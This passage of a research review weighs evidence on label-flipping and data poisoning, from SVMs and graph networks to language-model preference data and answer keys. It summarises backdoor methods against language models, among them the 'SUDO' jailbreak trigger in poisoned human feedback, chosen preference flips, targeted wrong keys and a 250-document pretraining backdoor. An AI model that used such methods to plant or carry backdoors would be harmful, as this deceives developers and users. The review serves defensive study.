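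The table gives final accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews. The last column is for the paper's defence, FLORAL, applied to the same features as the SVM.

| Labels flipped | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | SVM on RoBERTa features | FLORAL on RoBERTa features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 83.6% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
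| 35% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

When Bal and colleagues' attack flipped 2,000 of the 20,000 labels, RoBERTa's score fell by less than one point. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning is safe, because the attack's first flips may have been poor choices. When a model classifies a review correctly and confidently, both the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so the attack tends to start with reviews classified less confidently. Those lie near the decision boundary, where flips did the least harm to SVMs. BadLabel, the strongest attack on networks trained from scratch, tends to flip confidently classified examples instead. To flip 40% of the labels, Bal and colleagues' attack has to include many such examples, which may explain why the damage grows so quickly. The comparison includes no random flips, so it doesn't show how much the choice of reviews mattered.

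Stopping training early would have helped at some poisoning levels. With 30% of labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy peaked at 86.8% before falling to 83.6%. With 40% flipped, the peak was only 77.9%. Bal and colleagues found these peaks using correctly labelled test data, which a developer under attack might not have.

At 40%, the SVM was 8.7 points more accurate than the fine-tuned network, but its features probably came from a RoBERTa model already trained on the correct labels. Bal and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but they describe fine-tuning RoBERTa on the reviews, extracting its features and then creating the poisoned labels with a model fine-tuned on the correct ones. If so, the SVM benefited indirectly from all 20,000 correct labels, while the fine-tuned network in the table was trained only on the poisoned set. The gap would then not be good evidence that developers should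 freeze the features and train only a last layer.

A developer who has only a poisoned dataset has no correctly labelled copy to learn such features from. A fair comparison would take the features from a RoBERTa not trained on the reviews' labels, to test whether freezing them helps, or from one fine-tuned on the poisoned labels, to test whether replacing the last layer can repair a poisoned network.

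### How much FLORAL adds

FLORAL, short for "Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning", trains an SVM while repeatedly flipping some of its labels, so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any of them. Each round works as follows:

1. Rank the training points by their influence on the current SVM, the value $\alpha_i$ from the earlier account of support vectors.
2. Take the $2k$ most influential points and flip the labels of $k$ of them, chosen at random.
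3. Take one training step on these labels, then adjust the $\alpha_i$ so that they satisfy the SVM's constraints again.
4. Go back to the labels on file and start the next round. Training on the film reviews took 1,000 rounds.

Bal and colleagues prove that the procedure converges if it starts close enough to a stable solution, but the proof doesn't cover accuracy.

If the labels are already poisoned, FLORAL can also undo some of the damage. A wrongly labelled point on the wrong side of the boundary has the maximum $\alpha_i$, so FLORAL is likely to flip it. With two classes, this second flip restores the true label. On the artificial Moon dataset, FLORAL restored 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels.

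On the film reviews, FLORAL was barely more accurate than a plain SVM trained on the same features. With 40% of the labels poisoned, FLORAL beat fine-tuned RoBERTa by 9.2 points, and the plain SVM beat it by 8.7. With 25% and 30% poisoned, FLORAL added only about a tenth of a point to the plain SVM's accuracy.

FLORAL helped more on two smaller problems. Bal and colleagues trained on 500 two-dimensional points from the Moon dataset and flipped the labels of those farthest from a linear boundary. On MNIST, they used only ones and sevens and flipped the labels of influential support vectors, much as FLORAL does during training. The network in the last column has two small hidden layers.

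| Dataset and share flipped | Plain SVM | FLORAL | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, none | 96.8% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Moon, 5% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Moon, 10% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 85.5% |
| Moon, 25% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 64.7% |
| MNIST, none | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, 5% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, 10% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, 25% | 74.1% | 83.0% | 73.8% |

On Moon, the network lost 3.4 points of accuracy with 25 flipped labels and 10.5 with 50, while the SVM lost 1.1 and 6.8. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the disputed claim were true, and it suggests that using a neural network gives no protection when there are only a few hundred training labels. On MNIST, the network and the SVM lost about the same amount with 10% and 25% of labels flipped. At 10%, the network could have avoided most of its loss by stopping training early, since its accuracy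 peaked at 98.2%. FLORAL's advantage on MNIST may be partly because it trains on flips similar to the attack, although Bal and colleagues also report gains there against alfa-tilt.

### Poisoned images and a trustworthy extractor

A developer can avoid the problem with RoBERTa's features by using an extractor that learned without labels. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested how easily an attacker can poison a linear layer trained on top of such an extractor. They used two extractors, one trained on CIFAR-10's images and the other on ImageNet's. In both cases, the linear layer was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images plus 1,500 poisoned ones, an extra 3%.

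These experiments show how fragile the last layer is, even though they attack inputs rather than labels. Every added image kept the label of the real image it started from, and the attacker flipped no existing labels.

| What the attacker could add | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 extractor | Accuracy, ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.71% | 93.03% |
| Any feature vectors | 53.10% | 50.01% |
| Images with any pixel values | 60.17% | 53.68% |
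| Images close to real ones | 87.21% | 88.63% |

When the attacker could insert feature vectors directly, adding 3% cut accuracy by 37 to 43 points, even though the vectors for the CIFAR-10 extractor were only slightly larger than normal. A linear layer can therefore be vulnerable even when its features are good. The protection comes from the difficulty of finding a realistic image that the extractor maps to a harmful point. Without limits on the pixels, Gradient Canceling, the attack in the last two rows, produced noise with values about 100 times the normal range for the CIFAR-10 extractor and 290 times for the other. A simple range check would catch those images.

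Lu and colleagues narrowed the gap with a method that computes harmful features and then searches for images that produce them. With the CIFAR-10 extractor, the method lowered accuracy by 6.30 points while keeping pixels in the normal range. With the ImageNet extractor, accuracy fell by 21.53 points, but about 12% of the poisoned images had abnormal pixel values. After they removed those images, the drop was 7.21 points.

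An attacker who flips labels can relabel a dog as "cat" to get a "cat" example whose features lie among those of dogs, without constructing an image. This could make label flips more effective than altered images against frozen features. But 1,500 flips would mislabel only 30% of CIFAR-10's dogs, and if the extractor puts all dogs in one tight cluster, the linear layer should still classify them as dogs. We can't tell from the experiments with altered images which effect is stronger.

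Freezing the extractor does prevent an attack from corrupting its features. In another test, the attacker slightly altered every training image so that a network would learn the alterations instead of the objects. Accuracy fell to 19.93% for a network trained from scratch. It was 68.79% when training started from the CIFAR-10 extractor and updated all of it, and 82.16% when the extractor stayed frozen. Wrong labels can't corrupt frozen features either, which is why Dey and Islam's audit of flipped labels used a frozen extractor.

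### Graph networks learn from a handful of labels

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and often learns from labels on only a small share of them. In each layer of a common design, the graph convolutional network, a node's new features are an average over itself and its neighbours, multiplied by trained weights:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(l)}\cdot \mathrm{mean}\big\{h_j^{(l-1)} : j \text{ is } i \text{ or a neighbour of } i\big\}\Big).$$

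The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After two layers, each node's features contain information from everything within two links.

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, argue that this lets a few wrong labels affect large parts of the graph. Averaging makes the features of linked nodes alike, so a wrong label on one node teaches the network the wrong class for its neighbourhood, even though the labels themselves don't travel along the links. Suppose a graph has 3,000 papers in seven classes, with 20 labels per class. There is then one label for about every 21 papers, and an attacker can mislabel most of the labelled papers in one class by flipping only 11 labels, or 8% of the total.

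Attackers have also used the link to frozen features. Without the ReLU, the averages in a graph network depend only on the graph and the inputs, so they act as fixed features, and training a single weight matrix on top is a convex problem. Bissessur and colleagues explain that attacks on graph networks use this simplification, or a similar one for very wide networks, to solve the bilevel problem approximately. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* covers proofs of robustness for such networks.

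Two of the three attacks that Bissessur and colleagues tested come from *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024), which also covers pitfalls in earlier work on the subject. Such pitfalls matter because a test or validation set with correct labels can make a model look more robust than a developer could make it in practice, as with RoBERTa's peak accuracy in the film review experiment.

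The defence that Bissessur and colleagues propose, CoLAT, extends FLORAL's idea to graphs. It relies on the fact that linked nodes often belong to the same class:

1. Train the classifier on the current labels.
2. Train a second network to give each node a vector $z_i$ of length 1. For two linked nodes with the same label, the loss is $1 - z_i^\top z_j$, which pulls their vectors together. For two with different labels, it is $\max(0,\, z_i^\top z_j - \gamma)$, which pushes them apart until their similarity falls to $\gamma$.
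3. Score each node by the average loss on its links.
4. Give the $k$ nodes with the highest scores the label that the classifier considers least likely, excluding the current one, then repeat from the first step.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and a node has a similarity of 0.9 to each of its neighbours. Its score is 0.1 if it has the same label as all of them and 0.4 if its label differs from all of theirs, so CoLAT is more likely to select it in the second case. The second network is separate from the classifier because a high loss in the classifier might only mean that a node is hard to classify.

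Bissessur and colleagues report that CoLAT consistently did better than existing defences on several standard graphs. The comparison is fairly easy to win, because all but one of the earlier defences were built for random noise, not deliberate attacks. All three attacks also predate CoLAT. An attacker who knew about it could flip several linked nodes to the same wrong class, so that their labels still agreed.

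Sparse labels may limit the method too. If 5% of nodes have labels and these are spread at random, only one link in 400 joins two labelled nodes. The loss in step 2 compares the labels at both ends of a link, so it can use very few links unless the developer fills in the missing labels. Step 4 can restore a true label directly when there are two classes. With seven, a classifier that already recognises the true class would assign a different wrong label, though this may still help by breaking up the attacker's pattern.

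### Wrong labels in the model's input

Some pretrained models need no further training. A tabular foundation model, pretrained to make predictions from tables, receives labelled rows as context along with the new rows it has to classify. Flipped labels in the context affect the next prediction and stop mattering once someone replaces them, so the attacker doesn't have to foresee how training will go.

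In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, 2,000 labelled records of network traffic, half of them malicious. They relabelled some of the malicious records as benign and measured accuracy on 1,000 other records. The table shows averages over five runs on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of benign and malicious traffic.

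| Labels flipped | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.92% | 99.10% |
| 10% | 99.64% | 99.22% |
| 20% | 98.90% | 88.24% |

In a separate test without wrong labels, both models reached about 99.8% accuracy, so flipping 5% of the labels made little or no difference. With 20% flipped, TabICL lost more than 11 points, and its accuracy varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The results were similar on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices, where TabPFN-2.5 reached 99.6% and TabICL reached 86.9% with 20% of labels flipped.

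The attack flipped labels in only one class. If the percentages refer to the whole context, as they do in the same study's backdoor test, 20% means 400 of the 1,000 malicious records were flipped, so most records in that class still had the correct label. TabPFN-2.5 kept its accuracy, as expected from averaging, while TabICL failed well before the attacker had a majority. Two pretrained models given the same context can therefore respond very differently, and the study doesn't explain why.

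Nassiri and colleagues don't describe searching for the most harmful records to flip, so their results provide little evidence about well-chosen flips. The task was also easy, with nearly perfect initial accuracy, which leaves a wide margin before errors appear. They trained XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, on correct labels, so its steady accuracy of 99.8% is a check on the set-up and doesn't show that it tolerates flips better.

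Their backdoor was much more effective. With 10 poisoned rows among 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of triggered malicious records as benign, and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign. But the attacker added the trigger to those rows as well as changing their labels, so the result doesn't show that changing labels alone could plant a backdoor in a context.

Language models can also learn a task from labelled examples in the prompt, often so few that a poisoning budget in percent means little. With five examples, one wrong label is already 20%. In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) poisoned examples of this kind, tweets about a respiratory virus labelled by sentiment, but they changed words in the tweets and kept the labels. They report that the attack changed 67% of the predictions and that accuracy rose from 33% to 37%. They also state that a placeholder function simulated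 the model's predictions for demonstration purposes. The study is therefore not evidence about mislabelled examples, or about how a real language model reacts to reworded ones.

The result for tabular models may not carry over to language models either. A tabular model learns what the labels "0" and "1" stand for only from its context, but a language model has already learned what "positive" means. A wrong label on an obviously angry tweet could therefore have no effect, or it could lead the model to use the word differently. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by flipping one label at a time and comparing familiar words such as "positive" with arbitrary symbols that have no prior meaning for the model.

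## What happens when the labels are preferences or rewards for a language model?

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant partly by training it on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to a prompt a person or another model judged better. An attacker who flips a label marks the rejected answer as the better one, without changing the prompt or either answer. Crowd workers supply many of these labels, so a dishonest annotator needs no special access to flip them. Poisoned pretraining documents are a different problem because they have no labels to flip.

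### From a preference to a model's behaviour

The usual training method assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and the loss for one label is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}})$.

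In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model with this loss. The language model then writes answers, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to increase their reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It computes an answer's reward by comparing the answer's probability under the language model being trained with its probability under the starting model.

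Suppose 90% of judges prefer answer A. The log-odds, which equal the difference in reward, are $\ln(0.90/0.10)=2.20$. Flipping 5% of the labels at random lowers the share preferring A to $0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.05=0.86$ and the log-odds to 1.82, so A still has a clearly higher reward. As with any two classes, random flips below 50% can't reverse a majority, however narrow.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can reverse a narrow preference. If 52 of 100 judges prefer answer A to answer B, flipping 5% of the votes at random leaves A with 51.8% on average, but flipping five votes for A leaves it with 47%. Training can magnify the change. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, then in the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, the log-odds of the model giving A instead of B are the reward difference divided by $\tau$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from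 the starting model. With $\tau=0.1$, a common setting, those five flips lower the model's probability of giving A instead of B from 69% to 23%. Actual training only approximates this solution.

Most preference datasets have fewer than a hundred judges per pair. In the widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, one annotator ranked each pair, so the reward model has to average over similar comparisons. The share of wrong labels among those comparisons matters more than the share in the whole dataset.

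### What label flips can do on their own

When the reward is a linear function of frozen features, $r = w^\top\phi$, the attacker can calculate exactly how flipping a label changes the training gradient. Let $d$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other. The correct label contributes the gradient $-\sigma(-w^\top d)\,d$, and the flipped label contributes $+\sigma(w^\top d)\,d$. Since $\sigma(-w^\top d) + \sigma(w^\top d) = 1$, the flip changes the gradient by exactly $d$, whatever the current weights are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the same observation for DPO with log-linear policies, where the change doesn't depend on the current policy.

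Two sets of flips whose vectors $d$ have the same sum therefore train the same reward model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses this to reduce the number of flips that existing attacks need. If answer length were the only feature, for example, flipping one pair whose answers differ by 100 words would have the same effect as flipping five pairs that differ by 20. With thousands of features, the method uses a linear program to find the smallest change to the labels that keeps the sum, then rounds the result to whole flips. It needs many more comparisons than features, roughly five times as many in the paper's artificial data. The attack also needs more flips as the number of features grows.

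Kusaka and colleagues tested it on an attack by Wang and colleagues that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, but leaves every prompt and answer in the training data unchanged. For this test, Kusaka and colleagues trained the whole language model with DPO, so the features weren't frozen and the theory was only an approximation.

| Preference data and model | Extra length, 5% flipped | Extra length, fewer flips | Flips saved |
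|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |

The largest savings came with a weaker effect, as Phi-3.5-mini's answers lost half of their added length on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons. The table can't show how much of the saving comes from better-chosen flips because it doesn't include a run of the original attack at the reduced budget. In the first column of results, which matters more for the claim in dispute, an attack that could change only labels, with a budget of 5%, roughly doubled the length of one model's answers, although the estimate is uncertain.

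Making a model harmful by flipping labels alone took far more flips. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO on 42,537 comparisons in which annotators had picked the more harmless answer. Flipping a deliberately chosen 25% of the labels did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random. Randomly flipping half the labels leaves no information in them about harmlessness, so the chosen flips roughly erased what the model could learn from the labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider flipping 25% of the labels impractical. Length may be easier to attack because it is a single property on which most pairs of answers differ, whereas harmfulness takes many forms.

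### Adding a trigger to the prompt

An attacker who can also edit prompts needs to poison much less data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained that word. This attack changes prompts as well as labels, but in the pipeline they studied, annotators both write the prompts and judge the answers.

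Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 examples) cut a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the trigger "SUDO" from 73.3% to 42.5%. Poisoning 5% cut it to 28.2%, close to the 27% the model would score if it reversed all of its original judgements. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger didn't fall. A small share of poisoned examples is enough because every training comparison containing "SUDO" has a wrong label.

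Corrupting the final language model was harder. In both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, the backdoor appeared after PPO only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO ran for two epochs instead of one, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder. The murder backdoor hardly spread to other topics.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried the same kind of trigger on DPO and chose which examples to poison. They trained a model on the correct labels, then picked the comparisons in which it most clearly favoured the better answer. The gradient formula above implies that these labels have almost no effect on training when correct, but nearly the maximum effect when flipped.

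The next table gives the results after five epochs. The score is the difference in harmfulness between answers with and without the trigger, measured by a reward model trained on correct labels. A score of zero means the trigger has no effect.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% chosen | 1% chosen | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.57 |
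| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 6.27 |

Choosing which examples to poison clearly helped, but the paper's headline figure of 0.5% overstates the benefit. At that share, the chosen poison was less than 60% as effective as 5% of random poison on all three models. The best examples also depend on the model being attacked. Those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model may lose much of the advantage.

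Filtering by loss gave little protection. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned examples when they had been chosen deliberately, but it failed when they had been picked at random, and a developer doesn't know which kind to expect.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two attacks on 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. One attack rewrites answers to mention a brand or a political topic and adds a trigger to the prompt. It changes no labels, so it provides little evidence about flipped labels. The other attack swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the comparisons and adds a trigger. With the trigger present, this swap lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but their honesty scores by at most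 12. Without the trigger, scores usually changed by less than two points.

Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models are sometimes more vulnerable and sometimes less. The mixed results come from the attack that rewrites answers. In the attack that swaps labels, the average drop in score was larger for the bigger model in every family they tested at several sizes. In Qwen-2.5, it grew steadily from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 at 32 billion. Larger models may have dropped more because their scores started higher.

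A trigger can also affect cases that the attacker never included. In another test, Fu and colleagues marked poisoned prompts with the year 2024 or 2025 and clean prompts with 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026, which was not in the training data, it was 28.

rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, barely helped. It reduced the average damage from 30.0 to 28.6 points on Llama-2-7b, while IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting, reduced it to 22.7.

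### Does reinforcement learning dilute the poison?

Rando and Tramèr needed ten times as much poison to change the final model as to corrupt the reward model. A plausible reason is that PPO can only reinforce answers that the language model itself generates. Suppose a safe model gives a harmful answer to 1% of triggered prompts. With 212 triggered prompts, PPO would reward harmful behaviour about twice per epoch, and with 2,127 about 21 times. In DPO, by contrast, the poisoned comparison already contains a harmful answer, and each training step on it makes that answer more likely.

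Two results weaken the evidence for this explanation. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning 10% of the data at random did similar damage under both methods, and they report that random poisoning starts to work at around 4% to 5% in each. In the table above, randomly poisoning 0.5% of the data had no visible effect under DPO, but the same share badly corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, even though DPO and the reward model both use the Bradley–Terry loss. Part of the tenfold gap therefore seems to come from the difference between ranking two given answers and writing a harmful one, which a model trained with DPO also has to do.

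Pathmanathan and colleagues still suspect that PPO's two stages protect it against deliberately chosen poisoned examples, because selecting examples by their reward difference had not helped Rando and Tramèr's attack. But that selection gave no consistent advantage even on the reward model, before reinforcement learning began. It did worse than random selection with 0.5% of the data poisoned and better with 3%. Isolating the effect of PPO would require training both methods on the same data, with the same chosen examples poisoned.

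Reinforcement learning does not remove every kind of poison either. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews earlier attacks, including one in which Wang and colleagues' label flips produced longer answers after full RLHF. Reinforcement learning can even help a backdoor generalize. Rando and Tramèr's trigger worked on unseen prompts and topics after PPO, but not when they used only supervised fine-tuning on their poisoned data.

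### When the answer key is wrong

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer against a key or a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A wrong answer in the key acts like a flipped label, because the question stays the same but training rewards the wrong answer.

A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, gives each a reward $R$ of 1 or 0, and computes

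$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and makes the same popular mistake in four of its answers:

| The model's answers | Advantage, correct key | Advantage, key lists the popular mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correct | +0.77 | −0.58 |
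| 4 with the popular mistake | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 2 with other mistakes | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If the key instead lists a number that none of the 16 answers contains, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The harm therefore depends on whether the model would ever give the wrong answer in the key. An image classifier with ten classes, by contrast, can always predict the wrong label it was given. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that wrong answers to such questions form an open set without clear class boundaries, which makes many methods for noisy labels unsuitable.

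In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on mathematics tests even when trained with random or incorrect rewards. If wrong rewards did no harm, poisoning them would be pointless. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the test problems in pretraining and that such gains seldom transfer to models like Llama. In its tests on newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its starting ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that faulty rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

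Contamination doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards, combined with GRPO's limit on the size of updates, mainly change how varied a model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that asked it to solve a maths problem but contained random tokens instead of the problem, with rewards decided by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. The rewards held no information about correctness, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

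The harm from wrong answer keys is the gap between a model trained on them and the same model trained on correct keys, so a gain over the starting model doesn't rule it out. Shao and colleagues also measured this gap, and with a key that was supposedly 100% wrong, it was less than five points on MATH-500, a standard test. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that key and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize a correct answer written in a different form.

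After removing those, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and about the same as when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong keys came from the same model's own mistakes, as in the worked example, so it learned to collect rewards easily. Training with random integers as keys left the model worse than before training. Rare lucky matches may explain this, since a single match among 16 answers gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice the largest value in the table.

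With 10% of the answer keys wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced randomly selected keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most of seven combinations of model and subject, results stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the keys wrong. The two studies differ more in tone than in their measurements. But in the second study, Llama learned wrong answers to MATH problems almost as fast as right ones.

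Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the errors they found in 372 of them (62%). Across five models, training on the original versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a condition for when noisy rewards reverse learning. Let $J$ be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Training makes correct answers more common when $J$ is positive, though more slowly as noise increases, but wrong answers come to dominate when $J$ is negative. Experiments on programming tasks also found this change at $J=0$. If 5% of an otherwise perfect checker's verdicts are flipped at random, $J$ is $0.95-0.05=0.90$, so the model still learns.

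But a wrong key causes the same grading error every time the question comes up. The checker never accepts the correct answer to that question and sometimes accepts a wrong one. $J$ is therefore negative for that question, even if it is strongly positive across the dataset. An attacker could put all the wrong keys in one type of problem, such as tax calculations or a particular security check in code, where few correct keys would counteract them. The experiments on maths keys spread the errors across the dataset, so they measured the loss of general ability and did not test this targeted attack.

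Almost all of the evidence on preferences and answer keys comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them released in 2023 or 2024. Zhu and Kang's experiments include the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, but with natural errors rather than deliberately chosen ones. Applying the budgets measured here to the largest current models is extrapolation, especially since developers may combine several training stages and check their labels in ways these experiments did not.

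## Does damage follow the share of wrong labels or their number, and what can be guaranteed?

An attacker who can flip 250 labels controls 0.5% of a dataset of 50,000 examples, but only 0.0005% of a dataset of 50 million. If damage depends on the share of wrong labels, the attack hardly matters in the larger dataset, but if it depends on their number, the larger dataset gives no protection. Most poisoning experiments can't separate the two because they use a single dataset size, so every extra flip also raises the share.

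Whether the share or the number of wrong labels matters should depend on whether similar examples have correct labels. If many do, the attacker has to outnumber them, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of flips needed. Availability attacks target ordinary inputs, which resemble many correctly labelled examples, so the share should matter. The attacks on linear SVMs fit this pattern, since the share of labels the attacker had to flip stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. If an attack uses a trigger that never occurs in clean data, adding clean data adds no correctly labelled examples of the trigger, so the number should matter.

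### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data separately. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text and repeated each run with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

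Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. It counted as a success if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

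Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They estimate that the number needed in fine-tuning grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the dataset size. If the number were exactly proportional to $\log\log n$, it would rise by about a quarter between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors in a model that calls software tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, but its threshold was about 750 to 1,000.

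The number of poisoned examples an attack needs does, however, depend on the learning rate and the order of the data. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, it ranged from 20 to 90 as the learning rate changed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning a Llama model, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero, whereas the same clean data mixed in with the poison barely weakens the backdoor.

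### Why this says little about flipped labels

The attacker in Souly and colleagues' study wrote whole documents, including the trigger, which an attacker who only flips labels can't do. A count of 250 documents is also hard to compare with a count of labels, because a language model learns to predict every token. With at least 400 random tokens each, 250 documents give the model at least 100,000 wrong targets.

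In a label-only backdoor such as FLIP, the attacker relies on faint traces of the trigger in ordinary images. Other images with similar traces keep their correct labels, so clean data can counteract the attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which a backdoor's effect depends on the poisoned share and the trigger's strength. This may be because clean inputs also vary in the trigger's direction and so help determine how the model responds to the trigger.

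FLIP's published results only partly test whether damage follows the number of wrong labels or their share. Against a ResNet-18, 300 or 500 flips worked about as often on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, which has half as many images. This could mean that the number matters more than the share, but the attacked class is also only a tenth as large in Tiny-ImageNet, so the same flips could cover a much larger part of it. A better test would run the same attack with the same number of flips on a tenth, a third and all of one dataset.

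### The lethal dose conjecture

These experiments measure what ordinary training tolerates. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison the best possible defence could tolerate. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can reliably classify a particular input. They conjecture that no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than about

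$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 examples and $n = 500$, the limit would be on the order of 100. For a given input, $n$ is fixed, so the tolerable number grows with the dataset and the tolerable share stays near $1/n$. Inputs that are harder to learn have a lower limit.

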